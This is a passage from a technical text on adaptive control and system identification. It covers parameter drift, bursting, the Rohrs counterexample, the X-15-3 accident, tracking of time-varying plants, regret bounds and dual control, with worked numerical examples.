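According to the formula, halving the permitted error quadruples the data required. Raising confidence requires much less extra data. Reducing δ from 5 percent to 0.05 percent adds about as much as five more state variables would. The dependence on dimension is mild here only because noise enters every state variable directly, which keeps λ at 1 or above. In a chain where noise and input enter at one end and each variable passes on a tenth of its signal, λ would fall by a factor of 100 with each added variable. This is how the exponential data requirements mentioned earlier can arise.

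The best input depends on A, which the experiment is meant to find. Ito and Proutiere's method therefore begins with equal power in all inputs, makes a rough estimate of A, and redistributes the power to strengthen the weakest direction. In a simulation with four state variables, the initial phase took 850 of 25,000 steps, and by the end the estimation error was close to that obtained with an input designed with knowledge of A. The proof assumes that the operator can reset the plant to zero after the initial phase. Few plants in live operation would allow this, but the method worked without a reset in the simulation.

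### Methods that replay stored data

Some adaptive methods promise correct parameters without persistent excitation. The best known is *concurrent learning*, which stores selected past measurements and uses them again at every update, along with the newest one. If S is the sum of φφᵀ over the stored points, the error equation becomes

dθ̃/dt = −γ·(φφᵀ + S)·θ̃

If S has an inverse, the error shrinks exponentially even if the plant stays at rest from then on. The two steps worked by hand at the start had regressors (1, 1) and (1.4, −1.4), and storing just those two points gives S an energy of 2 in its weakest direction. But points recorded under u(t) = −y(t) give an S with no inverse, no matter how many are stored.

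Concurrent learning still needs excitation in every direction, but only once, so Cao and colleagues class it among the methods that require excitation over a finite interval. They also discuss *dynamic regressor extension and mixing*, which converts the regressor into a scalar signal. Its conditions are never stricter than persistence of excitation and are sometimes weaker, but the scalar signal must still have enough energy for the estimates to converge.

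Needing excitation only once is an advantage where each experiment is expensive or disruptive, but it makes the estimates depend heavily on the stored data. With noise of the usual size, two points like those above leave a typical error of about 0.3 in b̂, when b is only 0.5, and replaying them cannot reduce that error. The stored points also describe the plant as it was when they were recorded. If someone has since opened a window, they will pull the estimates towards the constants of a room with the window shut.

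## Parameter drift, bursting and unmodelled dynamics

An adaptive controller that reuses old data may be fitting its estimates to a plant that has since changed. Discarding old data avoids this, but the estimates then depend on recent signals, which may contain very little information about the plant when control is good. The estimates can wander in directions that recent data do not constrain, which engineers call *parameter drift*.

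### Drift that the prediction error hides

Suppose the heated room runs with a least-squares estimator that discounts its data by 2 percent per step, so most of the weight falls on the last 50 steps or so. Control has been good and, apart from its response to the output, the input has varied with a standard deviation of only 0.1. The typical error in b̂ is then about 0.5, as large as b itself. About one time in six, b̂ is negative, which would mean that heating cools the room. Such errors are hard to detect from the prediction errors. An error of 0.5 in b̂, multiplied by an input of 0.1, shifts the prediction by 0.05 degrees, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, so the typical prediction error rises by only half a percent.

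A disturbance correlated with the input can do more harm than noise. Suppose the heater's power varies by 0.01 around its usual setting, and something else cools the room by 0.01 degrees whenever the power is 0.01 higher and warms it by 0.01 degrees whenever the power is 0.01 lower. The room then behaves exactly as if b were −0.5 instead of 0.5. The estimator converges to −0.5, and its prediction error goes to zero. If the heater's power later rises by 2 units, the model predicts one degree of cooling, but the room warms by about one degree.

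Tsakalis (1997) proves a general version of this in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*. For a wide class of estimators, a suitably chosen disturbance, however small, can lead the estimates to any wrong value while the signals are weak. When the signals grow, the resulting prediction error depends on how wrong the estimates are and how large the signals become, but hardly at all on the size of the disturbance. This is a worst case, but feedback makes it more likely than it sounds, because the controller computes the input from an output that already contains the disturbance.

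### From drift to burst

Drifted estimates do damage once a controller acts on them, and a first-order plant is enough to show how this leads to bursting. Take

dy/dt + c·y = b·u

with b = c = 1, and suppose the designer wants deviations from the target r to die out at the rate d = 5. A certainty-equivalent controller then uses

u = −[(d − ĉ)/b̂]·y + (d/b̂)·r

With this controller, deviations change over time as e^(pt), where

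p = −c − b·(d − ĉ)/b̂

Engineers call p the *pole* of the closed loop. Deviations shrink if p is negative and grow if p is positive. With correct estimates, p = −5 as intended.

While the target stays constant, the data reveal only the ratio of b to c, as with the constant input earlier, so the estimates can drift together as long as their ratio stays right. For any such pair, the pole simplifies to

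p = −b·d/b̂

Suppose b̂ and ĉ have both drifted from 1 to 0.5. The pole is now at −10, the output is still exactly on target, and the loop even corrects deviations twice as fast as before. But if both estimates drift on to −0.5, the pole is at +10, and a deviation of 0.001, too small to notice, would grow to 22 within one time unit.

The instability makes the output and input swing, which provides enough data to estimate b and c separately, and the estimates return to about 1. The pole goes back to −5 and the output settles on its target. Once the signals are quiet again, the drift restarts.

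Real plants usually fail before b̂ changes sign. At b̂ = ĉ = 0.1 the feedback gain is 49 and the pole should be at −50. Few plants behave like a first-order model at that speed, because sensors, motors and linkages add small delays. These delays are *unmodelled dynamics*, plant behaviour that the chosen model cannot represent.

Bursting doesn't even require noise or drift in an untested direction. Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, gives a very simple example:

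y(t+1) = a·y(t) + h + u(t)

Here a is 1.5 and h is a constant disturbance that the model leaves out. The controller uses u(t) = −â·y(t) + 1 to hold the output at 1. When the output is at 1, the estimator can account for h only by raising â to 1.5 + h. The output and the predictions are then correct, but the loop multiplies each deviation by a − â = −h. With h = 0.9, deviations still die out. Above about 0.95 (for Åström's settings of the estimator), they grow, alternating in sign. Once the swings are large, h is small compared with 1.5·y, so â falls back towards 1.5 and the swings shrink. Then â slowly rises again.

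Åström also describes bursts that come directly from noise, since adaptation feeds sensor noise into the controller's gains. In the simplest linear system with a noisy coefficient, the output has a fat-tailed distribution, so large excursions are much more common than under a normal distribution. If the noise in the coefficient is strong enough, the output's variance is infinite.

### The MIT rule and the speed of adaptation

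An adaptive loop with one parameter and no noise can still become unstable if it adapts too fast. The MIT rule is the classic case. In continuous time it reads

dθ/dt = −γ·e·(∂e/∂θ)

where θ is a controller setting and e is the plant's output minus the reference model's output. Suppose θ is a gain that multiplies a command r before it reaches a second-order plant,

d²y/dt² + a₁·dy/dt + a₂·y = k·θ·r

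and the reference model is the same plant with θ at its correct value. The sensitivity ∂e/∂θ is then proportional to the model's output yₘ, so the rule becomes dθ/dt = −γ·e·yₘ, with the constant absorbed into γ. If r is constant and yₘ has settled, the whole loop is linear, and it is stable if and only if

γ·k·r·yₘ < a₁·a₂

Let a₁, a₂, k and the correct θ all equal 1, so that yₘ = r. The condition becomes γr² < 1. With γ = 0.1, the loop converges for a command of 3 and goes unstable for a command of 3.5. Anderson calls the failure of the MIT rule "unpredictable", and it would seem so to a designer who chose γ carefully and tested the loop with small commands.

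The cause is delay. The rule accumulates errors, which delays an oscillation by a quarter of a cycle, and the plant adds another quarter at the frequency √a₂. A correction therefore arrives half a cycle late, when the error has changed sign, and makes the error larger. Whether the oscillation grows depends on how strong the corrections are at that frequency.

The condition can also be read as a limit on how fast θ adapts. If the plant responded instantly, θ would approach its correct value at the rate γ·k·r·yₘ/a₂. This rate has to stay below a₁, which is twice the rate at which the oscillations of an underdamped plant die out. Adaptation has to be slow enough for the plant to show the effect of one adjustment before many more are made. Dividing the correction by α + yₘ², where α is a small positive constant, removes the dependence on the size of the command, but the designer still has to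 choose γ to suit the plant's speed.

### The Rohrs counterexample

The adjustment rules that replaced the MIT rule came with stability proofs, but these assumed that the designer knew how many more poles than zeros the plant had. A first-order plant never delays a sinusoid by more than a quarter of a cycle, and the simplest proofs rely on this. Real plants have extra fast dynamics that delay high frequencies further.

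Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, simulated what happens when the assumption is false. Writing s for differentiation with respect to time, their plant is

y = [2/(s + 1)] · [229/(s² + 30s + 229)] · u

The designer models only the first factor, dy/dt = −y + 2u. The second factor adds two poles whose effects die out 15 times as fast, and it is close to 1 for slow signals. The controller, u = k_y·y + k_r·r, adjusts both gains to make the plant follow the reference model 3/(s + 3). If the designer's model were complete, the ideal gains would be k_y = −1 and k_r = 1.5, and stronger negative feedback would also be stable. With the two fast poles, the loop becomes unstable when k_y falls below about −17, and it then oscillates at 16.1 radians per second. The simulations start from the safe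 values k_y = −0.65 and k_r = 1.14.

| Reference r | Disturbance added to the output | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | Oscillation and gains grow steadily, then the loop goes unstable, within 20 seconds |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | No instability |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable within 72 seconds |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | Output seems to settle while k_y drifts, then unstable within 560 seconds |
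| 0 | 3.0 (constant) | The same, within 1,120 seconds |

In the first and third runs, the oscillation is at the frequency where the plant delays it by half a cycle (180 degrees), so the corrections reinforce it, as with the MIT rule. In the second run, at 8 radians per second, the delay is only 133 degrees, and the system stays stable.

The last two runs fail because the gains drift. The adjustment rule multiplies the error by the measured output and accumulates the product. A sinusoidal disturbance appears in both signals, and the product of two sinusoids of the same frequency generally has a nonzero average, so the gains keep moving in one direction. When the disturbance is constant and the target is zero, the error equals the measured output z, so the rule is dk_y/dt = −z². The gain never rises, and it falls whenever z is nonzero. As it falls, the feedback gets stronger and z shrinks from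 1.3 to below 0.1, so performance improves until the loop goes unstable.

Treating the plant as settled at each moment gives a time to instability of roughly 800 seconds. This time is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance, as Rohrs and colleagues also found, so a constant disturbance of 1 would destabilise the loop in two hours and one of 0.1 in more than eight days. They stress that a smaller disturbance only delays the instability. They add that filtering the measured output doesn't prevent it, and that filtering the error only lets a lower frequency destabilise the loop.

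They concluded in 1983 that existing adaptive algorithms could not be "serious practical alternatives to other methods of control". The journal version, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), is milder and accepts the algorithms where a "safety net", such as a switch to a backup controller known to be stable, can guarantee stability. It also discusses a defence that goes back at least to a 1982 paper by Anderson. With enough excitation, the ideal adaptive loop is exponentially stable and therefore tolerates some modelling error and disturbance. Rohrs and colleagues reply that the tolerable amount may be extremely small.

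Åström answered in a commentary printed directly after the paper. He didn't dispute the simulations, but he thought the explanation missed that a constant reference can determine only one parameter, while the controller was adjusting two. On this plant, every pair of gains with k_y + k_r = 0.5 gives the right steady output. These pairs form a line that includes both the ideal gains and (−17, 17.5), which is at the edge of instability, and disturbances can push the gains along it from one to the other. A sinusoidal reference determines both gains, but Åström added that it has to be slow enough for the model to be accurate and large enough to outweigh high-frequency inputs and noise. He summed up his advice as "don't fit a model to bad data". If the operator can't choose the reference, the controller should monitor the excitation and, when it is poor, either add a test signal or stop adapting.

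Åström's account explains the runs with a constant reference well. In the first run, the reference had more than enough spectral lines and its frequency alone caused the failure, which shows why his condition on frequency matters. By 1985 the two sides agreed on most of the engineering. Both accepted that the excitation has to be strong at low frequencies and that the published stability proofs do not guarantee stability on a real plant. They disagreed about how much this counted against adaptive control. Twenty years later, Anderson described the counterexample as an attempt "to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms" and treated it as one of several failures that engineers had to explain and remedy before they could trust the technology.

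### The loss of X-15-3

On 15 November 1967, the X-15 with the adaptive flight control system broke up in the air, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace accident to have killed a crew member in a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

This system, the MH-96, set its gain from the loop's own oscillation, so it had no parameter estimates that could drift, but it still depended on that oscillation being informative. At very high altitude the control surfaces have almost no effect, so raising the gain causes no oscillation, and the system drove the gain to its maximum. During re-entry the surfaces regain their effect, so the gain has to come down quickly. NASA found that slack in the mechanical linkage delayed this reduction. Large commands could also saturate the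 electronics and mask the oscillation that should have lowered the gain. The gain then rose too far, and the surfaces oscillated as fast as their actuators could move them. The same surfaces controlled pitch and roll, so saturation in pitch could take away roll control, and on two flights the pilot briefly lost it.

Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstruct the last flight second by second. One minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of a wing-tip experiment began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. The experiment had not been required to pass environmental tests because it was not considered flight-critical. Adams reported malfunction lights and later the loss of his pitch and roll dampers. The aircraft was slowly yawing to the right. Ground control kept telling him he was in good shape,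 and last did so 36 seconds before he reported a spin. His main attitude display had two modes, and his control inputs were consistent with his mistaking one for the other. After three turns the aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began to oscillate, and 17 seconds after that the aircraft started to break up.

The electrical disturbance started the accident, not the adaptive system, and Barshi and colleagues think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it when the malfunctions appeared. The MH-96 contributed because its design let a control-system failure interfere with the pilot's control, and because its oscillation in the dive produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft. Its tendency to oscillate near maximum gain was already known. Adams could probably have prevented the oscillation by disengaging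 the system when he switched to manual control, as the procedure required, but he had a very high workload and seems to have forgotten. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, likewise blame electrical, control and instrument failures together with poor interface design. The original investigation also named vertigo as a contributing factor, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*. Barshi and colleagues regard this as speculation and found no evidence that disorientation affected Adams during the boost phase or the experimental manoeuvres.

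In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft together with a reconstruction of the MH-96. They represented the electrical fault as a sudden 80 percent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand pitch and roll surface. The simulated aircraft drifted in heading to about 15 degrees, left its planned path near the peak and went into a spinning dive while the gain system oscillated. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking manoeuvre or the recovery from the spin. When Dydek and colleagues replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, designed around a stability proof that allows for lost effectiveness and saturated actuators, the aircraft completed its planned manoeuvre despite the same fault.

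They conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller, but the simulation doesn't support that claim. It shows that an 80 percent loss on one side would have been enough to cause something like the accident, not that such a loss occurred. The new controller was also designed for the kind of fault the simulation imposed, and the simulation didn't include a misread display or a ground controller giving false reassurance.

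### Remedies and what they cost

Annaswamy and Fradkov sort the responses to the robustness problem into two groups. Some keep the adjustment rule and rely on persistently exciting commands, while others modify the rule itself. Added excitation addresses the cause of drift, but it disturbs the output and has to avoid frequencies where the model is poor. Modifying the rule requires no added excitation, but it limits the harm from drift without removing the cause.

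A *dead zone* stops adaptation whenever the prediction error is small enough for the disturbance alone to explain it. This requires a bound on the disturbance. Drift continues if the bound is too low, and correctable errors remain if it is too high. In the Rohrs run with a constant disturbance of 3, a dead zone of 3 would have kept the loop safe but prevented any adaptation, because the measured error started at 1.3.

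*Projection* keeps the estimates within a set the designer considers possible. In the same run, a lower limit of −5 on k_y would have stopped the drift there. But if the set has to be wide, it may contain gains that destabilise the actual plant. In a simulation by Tsakalis, the plant is dy/dt = u plus a disturbance. The ideal feedback gain is −1, and projection allows values from −4 to 4. For 85 time units the reference is small and the disturbance, which never exceeds 0.5, acts like friction. The plant seems to stabilise itself, so the estimator moves the feedback gain towards +4. When the friction disappears and the reference rises to 1, the output bursts because the loop is unstable. This happens each time the sequence repeats.

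With a dead zone of 0.6 the bursts were much smaller, but the peak error came close to 2 while the reference was large. Tsakalis got better results by adding a second estimator that shrinks the projection set to the parameter values still consistent with the data. The first burst was about as bad as before, but the data from it ruled out the dangerous parameter values, and later bursts stayed small. The method needs a disturbance bound that always holds. If the disturbance exceeds the bound, the remaining constraints can contradict one another, and the estimator must be restarted.

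*Leakage*, also called sigma-modification, adds a term that slowly pulls the estimates towards zero or some other prior value:

dθ̂/dt = (usual correction) − σ·θ̂

In the Rohrs run with the constant disturbance, σ = 0.01 would stop k_y at about −5.8, well short of −17. But leakage also moves the gains when there is no disturbance. With a constant target, they move along the line k_y + k_r = 0.5 to the point closest to zero, where both are about 0.25. The output is then almost exactly on target, but deviations die out at a rate of 0.5 instead of the intended 3.

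On an unstable plant, leakage can also cause bursting. For dy/dt = y + 2u, it draws both gains towards −0.25, where the closed loop has a pole at +0.5. The gains drift towards this point while the output barely moves. Once they cross the stability boundary, the output leaves its target, its movement supplies new data, and the gains recover before starting to drift again. With a small σ, the output can never settle permanently. Tsakalis reports the same pattern for modified rules in general. They keep every signal bounded without any condition on excitation, but short bursts can keep recurring. Åström mentions a paper devoted to bursting in simple adaptive systems with leakage.

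Switching adaptation off during quiet periods, as Åström suggested, prevents the estimates from drifting. This works as long as the plant stays the same. If the plant's parameters move in a direction the signals do not excite, the frozen estimates become wrong without producing a prediction error, and a burst can follow when the signals become more active. Tsakalis proves that a dead zone has the same weakness. The worst-case error depends mainly on how far the plant's parameters can move and how large the signals become, however slowly the plant changes.

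## Tracking a system that changes while it is being identified

A plant's dynamics can change as heating elements wear out, aircraft burn fuel, or people change their habits. To track these changes, the estimator has to drop data about as fast as they become outdated, and the operator has to keep supplying new data informative enough to replace them.

### Three time scales

Every adaptive loop involves three time scales. The *loop dynamics* determine how long a deviation lasts under the current controller. *Identification* takes as long as the estimator needs to collect enough data for a useful estimate. The time scale of *plant change* is how long the parameters take to change enough to matter. The loop should be much faster than identification, and identification much faster than plant change.

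In the heated room with a gain of 1, the control loop shrinks a deviation to 1 percent of its size in five steps. Estimating b to within 0.05 takes about 100 steps if the input varies randomly with variance 1. Identification is therefore slower than the loop, but it can still track b as long as b moves by much less than 0.05 in 100 steps. If identification were as fast as the loop, the estimator would react to the effects of its own last adjustment, which is how the MIT rule fails under large commands.

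If the plant changes as fast as it is being identified, each estimate mixes data from different plants and need not lie between their true values. Suppose the plant is yₜ₊₁ = ayₜ + buₜ, and a falls from 0.9 to 0.8 between two noiseless measurements while b stays at 0.5. The output is 1 both times, and the input is first 0.1 and then 0. The next outputs are 0.95 and 0.8, and the only pair that fits both is â = 0.8 and b̂ = 1.5. The small change in a has made the estimate of b three times its true value, because the two measurements used nearly the same output and input. *Dynamic Regret Minimization for Control of Non-stationary Linear Dynamical Systems* (Luo, Gupta and Kolar, 2021) uses an example of this kind to show why least squares is hard to analyse on a drifting plant.

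A sudden component failure changes the plant within a single step, before the estimator can adapt. Suppose an unstable plant has a = 1.2 and b = 0.5, and its controller has the ideal gain of 2.4. If a fault removes nine-tenths of the actuator's effect, b drops to 0.05 and deviations grow by 8 percent per step. At that rate they double about every nine steps and grow about 2,200-fold in 100. A gain of 24 would restore control, but the estimator has to infer the change from data that still come mostly from the intact plant. The growing signals speed up learning, but something else may break before the estimator has learned enough.

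### Forgetting

Ordinary least squares cannot track a changing system for long, because each new observation corrects the estimate less as data accumulate. After 10,000 similar observations, a new one has a weight of about 1/10,000. The usual remedy is a *forgetting factor* λ, slightly below 1, which multiplies the weight of every old observation at each step. This gives the estimator a memory of about 1/(1 − λ) steps.

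A *constant-gain* estimator is simpler because it keeps no uncertainty matrix. It corrects its estimates by a fixed number m times the regressor times the prediction error. For a single parameter observed directly, the two methods soon become identical if m = 1 − λ.

Either way, the designer has to trade noise against lag, because a longer memory averages out more of the noise but makes the estimate fall further behind the plant.

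### The limit on tracking

The best possible compromise is easy to work out for one parameter θ that follows a random walk. At each step θ moves by a random amount with variance q, and the estimator sees z(t), which is θ plus noise of variance s². It updates its guess by

θ̂(t) = θ̂(t−1) + m·[z(t) − θ̂(t−1)]

Let P be the variance of the error in θ̂ once it has settled. Between updates, the movement of θ raises this variance to P + q. The update multiplies the old error by 1 − m and adds m times the new noise, so

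P = (1 − m)²·(P + q) + m²s²

P = [(1 − m)²q + m²s²] / [m(2 − m)]

For small m, P is roughly q/(2m) + ms²/2. As m rises, the lag term q/(2m) falls and the noise term ms²/2 grows. They are equal at m = √q/s, where P reaches its minimum of about s·√q. The approximation is good when q is much smaller than s².

With q = 0.01 and s = 1, the best gain is about 0.1, for which the exact formula gives P = 0.095. A gain of 0.02 gives 0.25, almost all from lag, and a gain of 0.5 gives 0.34, almost all from noise. Waiting longer does not bring the error below 0.095, because θ moves while the noise is averaging out.

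The operator can lower this minimum by using a larger signal. If θ multiplies an input of size u, the measurement is θ·u plus noise. Dividing by u replaces s with s/u, so the minimum error variance becomes about (s/u)·√q. Halving it requires doubling u, which takes about four times the probing power for as long as the plant keeps drifting. On a constant plant, the operator could get the same improvement by observing for twice as long at the original power.

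In the heated room, suppose b changes at each step by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01. Only the part of the input that doesn't follow the output can separate b from a. If that part has a standard deviation of 0.1, the typical error in b̂ can't fall below about 0.22. Reducing the error to 0.05 would require a standard deviation of 2, or 400 times the power, and the output would then vary almost as much as with no control (1.12 degrees against 1.15). If b were constant, the original signal would reduce the error to 0.05 in 10,000 steps, and the operator could then switch the signal off.

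That much precision is unnecessary, since a 10 percent error in b̂ raises the output variance by only about 1 percent. A test signal with a standard deviation of 0.3 is a better compromise. It limits the typical error to 0.13 but adds 9 percent to the output variance indefinitely.

### Estimator wind-up

When excitation is poor, forgetting makes the estimator's uncertainty grow exponentially in the untested directions. With a forgetting factor of λ = 0.98, it grows about 24,000-fold in 500 steps. Engineers call this *estimator wind-up*. Shin and Lee (2020) compare several remedies in *A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation*.

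*Directional forgetting* discounts old information only where new data can replace it. At each step, the version in *SIFt-RLS* (2024) splits the stored information into the part that the new measurement covers and the rest, and forgets only the covered part. Shin and Lee point out that directional methods generally converge more slowly, and that in some of them the correction gain can fall to zero in certain directions, so the estimator can no longer follow the plant in those directions.

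Their own method keeps uniform forgetting but adds a small amount δ of artificial information in every direction at each step:

R(t) = λ·R(t−1) + δ·I + φ(t)φ(t)ᵀ

where R is the inverse of the uncertainty matrix. In an untested direction, the uncertainty levels off at (1 − λ)/δ instead of growing without limit. For λ = 0.98 and δ = 0.02 the ceiling is 1. Without noise, their estimation errors stay bounded even with poor excitation, and with persistent excitation they converge exponentially. All these cures keep the estimator calm, but none of them tells it where the parameter has gone in the meantime.

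Constant-gain estimators have no uncertainty matrix to wind up. In *Stability of Certainty-Equivalent Adaptive LQR for Linear Systems with Unknown Time-Varying Parameters* (2025), Bartos, Köhler and colleagues combine one with a certainty-equivalent controller and prove stability without any excitation condition. Over any period, the sum of squared deviations is at most a constant plus a multiple of the summed squared disturbances and a multiple of the total distance the parameters have moved. The proof requires bounded disturbances, a fully measured state, a small step size, and parameters confined to a known set that is "small enough". Bartos and colleagues concede that it is difficult to say how small the set must be.

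They also simulated a two-dimensional quadrotor in an unknown, changing wind. The initial controller could not stabilise it, but the adaptive one brought it to rest when the wind died down and kept it from diverging when the wind persisted. The parameter estimates need not converge to the true values, though they did in a simplified, linear version of the model once the controller added exploratory noise. The guarantee is useful because operators often need only stability. However, it limits the total of the deviations more tightly than their size at any one moment, so a burst could still follow a long quiet period.

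### What drift costs over time

*Regret* is the extra cost a learning controller accumulates compared with one that knew the plant from the start. For a constant plant, it can grow as slowly as the square root of the running time T. For a drifting plant, Luo and colleagues prove that the best achievable rate, up to logarithmic factors, is

V^(2/5) · T^(3/5)

where V is the total distance the parameters travel. If the plant instead jumps between S constant settings, the rate is √(ST).

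The exponents come from a worst case in which the plant changes by L^(−1/4) every L steps. A change of this size is just small enough that it can't be detected within L steps without substantial extra regret. Learning a plant that stays constant for L steps adds about √L to the regret. Over T steps, V is therefore T·L^(−5/4) and the regret is T/√L, and eliminating L gives the formula.

Luo and colleagues' algorithm learns in blocks, each twice as long as the last, and adds less exploratory noise in the longer ones. At random moments it raises the noise to test whether the system has changed, using short tests with strong noise to detect large changes and long tests with weaker noise to detect small ones. If a new estimate differs too much from the previous block's, the algorithm discards its data and starts again. If the state grows too large, the algorithm switches to a backup controller.

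This works better than forgetting at a fixed rate. Luo and colleagues construct a plant that makes frequent small changes and occasional large ones, and show that a broad class of fixed-window methods has regret of at least order V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) on it, even with the best window. Large changes can be detected with little probing, but fixed-window methods don't exploit this.

Luo and colleagues make substantial assumptions. The controller measures the whole state, is given the cost function and several bounds on the plant, and always has a stabilising backup controller, however much the plant has changed. V must also grow more slowly than T. If the plant drifts at a steady rate, V grows in proportion to T, and so would the regret if the formula still held. They leave a guarantee for that case as an open problem, but regret proportional to T would agree with the permanent probing cost derived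 above.

Minasyan, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Online Control of Unknown Time-Varying Dynamical Systems*, prove that some regret of this kind is unavoidable. They show that on a plant whose response to the input varies at random from step to step with standard deviation σ, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least a constant times σT, compared with the best policy in a standard class. This regret comes from having to identify the changes, since *Adaptive Regret for Control of Time-Varying Dynamics* (Gradu, Hazan and Minasyan, 2020) shows that regret can grow more slowly than T on a changing plant if the controller is given the true dynamics after each action.

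Other regret bounds depend on how many times the system changes rather than how far it moves. Muthirayan, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Change Point Detection Approach for Online Control*, obtain regret of about Γ^(1/5)·T^(4/5) for Γ changes. They assume that the plant is stable without control and that the controller sees each disturbance after acting, which rules out many applications. In *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026), the controller chooses when to switch between unknown operating modes and learns at each switch which mode comes next. Apart from logarithmic factors, its regret depends on the numbers of switches and modes rather than the running time.

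### Detecting a change

A change detector has to balance delay against false alarms. A common criterion is to minimise the worst-case average delay while keeping the average time between false alarms above some β. *RoS-Guard* (2025) adopts this criterion for uncertain linear models. When β is large, the minimum for this delay is about ln(β)/D, where D is the average amount of evidence of the change that one observation provides.

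For a known shift in b of size Δ, a test signal of size u and noise of standard deviation s, D is Δ²u²/(2s²). Suppose b in the heated room drops from 0.5 to 0.4, u is 1, and the operator accepts one false alarm per 10,000 steps. The detection delay is then about 460 steps. For an 80 percent loss of heating, it is only 29 steps. With u = 0.1, the formula gives a delay of 46,000 steps for the smaller change. That is far longer than the time between false alarms, so the detector would be useless.

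Feedback makes this harder. *Detectability of Subtle Anomalies in Dynamical Systems via Log-Likelihood Ratio* (2026) considers plants that a controller holds near a fixed operating point, where a change neither shifts the average output nor makes the output diverge. In the room at a gain of 1.8, the drop in b to 0.4 raises the output variance by only 3 percent. The correlation between successive outputs rises from 0 to 0.18, which is a clearer sign. But an increase in a from 0.9 to 1.08 would have exactly the same effect, so without a test signal the operator can detect a change but can't tell whether a or b caused it.

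Searching a long record for changes at unknown dates requires stronger assumptions than estimating the parameters once, because some of the many candidate dates will show large errors by chance. *Structural Change Detection in Dynamic Systems* (2026) makes such an assumption and uses the resulting error bounds to limit the proportion of false detections.

### When the controller causes the change

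The formula s·√q treats q as a property of the plant that does not depend on what the controller does. This is reasonable for a heater that ages with the calendar, but not for one that wears faster the more its power varies. Suppose probing adds to the drift, so that q = 0.01 + 0.01u², and let s = 1 as before. The controller applies each estimate one step later, after θ has moved again, so the relevant error variance is P + q. With the best gain in each case, it is:

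| Size of the probing input u | Drift independent of probing | Drift increased by probing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.152 |
| 2 | 0.055 | 0.140 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.219 |

Stronger probing always reduces the error if the drift is independent of the input, but if probing adds to the drift, the error is smallest at a u of about 1.7 and probing harder than that increases it.

Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the changes provoked by probing go in random directions. If probing pushes θ in a particular direction, as when people adjust to a policy, the estimate describes the plant while it is being probed, and the plant may behave differently afterwards. The regret bound of Minasyan and colleagues doesn't cover this case either. They assume that the whole sequence of plants is fixed before control begins, and they say that their analysis relies on exploratory inputs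 being independent of changes in the dynamics. They write that extending it to plants that respond to the controller may require a different approach.

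## Dual control: acting and experimenting at once

The controllers described so far mostly get their excitation from a test signal or noise chosen separately from the control input. In 1960, the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum proposed choosing each input for both its immediate effect on the output and the information it would yield about the plant. He called this *dual control*. The part of the input that serves learning is called *probing*.

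### Making uncertainty part of the state

The simplest useful example is a plant in which only the input's effect is unknown:

y(t+1) = y(t) + b·u(t) + e(t+1)

Without control, a deviation neither fades nor grows by itself, and noise of variance 1 adds to it at every step. Suppose the controller's belief about b is a normal distribution with mean b̂ and variance P. After it applies u and sees the next output y′, Bayes' rule gives

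b̂′ = b̂ + [P·u/(1 + P·u²)]·(y′ − y − b̂·u)

P′ = P/(1 + P·u²)

The second line doesn't contain y′, so the controller can work out beforehand how much any input will reduce its uncertainty. Feldbaum's idea was to treat y, b̂ and P together as the state of a larger plant. The controller knows all three numbers, and it knows the probabilities with which they change, so choosing inputs becomes an ordinary planning problem. Its solution satisfies a *Bellman equation*, which works backwards from the final step:

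V(t; y, b̂, P) = min over u of E[ y′² + V(t+1; y′, b̂′, P′) ]

V is the lowest expected cost from time t onwards. The first term in the bracket is the immediate result of the input, and the second contains all later costs, which depend on u partly through P′. A certainty-equivalent controller ignores that dependence.

The equation is easy to write down but can rarely be solved. Fradkov and Polyak, in *Adaptive and Robust Control in the USSR*, describe one of Feldbaum's examples, which has a single unknown number and measurements equal to the squared distance from it. The calculations were so complicated that he couldn't give the optimal control explicitly. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, consider a plant with no dynamics, y = θ·u + noise, and even this problem generally has no closed-form solution.

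Solving for V numerically means tabulating it over all beliefs. With both a and b unknown in the heated room, it takes six numbers to describe a belief and the current temperature, so a table with 20 values for each number has 64 million entries. A plant with four state variables and one input needs at least 39 numbers, and no computer could store the table. Exact dual control is therefore limited to relatively small problems, according to *Reinforcement Twinning with Twin-Guided Bayesian Policy Search and Replay-Driven Identification* (2026), and practical versions approximate it, for example by planning a few steps ahead and replanning at each step.

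Sometimes probing has no benefit. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) recounts a theorem by Bar-Shalom and Tse that, for linear plants with quadratic costs, certainty equivalence is optimal if and only if the inputs don't affect the uncertainty. Derpich and Yüksel later found a flaw in the "only if" part, along with a counterexample.

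Wang and colleagues explain how an input can change the uncertainty without changing the expected future cost. A measurement that lowers the variance P also shifts the estimate b̂ at random, and the variance of that shift equals the drop in P. If later costs were b̂² + P, their expected value would therefore be the same for every input and information would have no value, whereas if they were P alone, all information would help. They split any future cost into a part whose expected value is the same for every input, which satisfies a heat equation, and a remainder that accounts for all of the incentive to explore.

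### One step worked by hand

Suppose y = 1, b̂ = 0.5 and P = 1. The expected square of the next output is

(y + b̂·u)² + P·u² + 1

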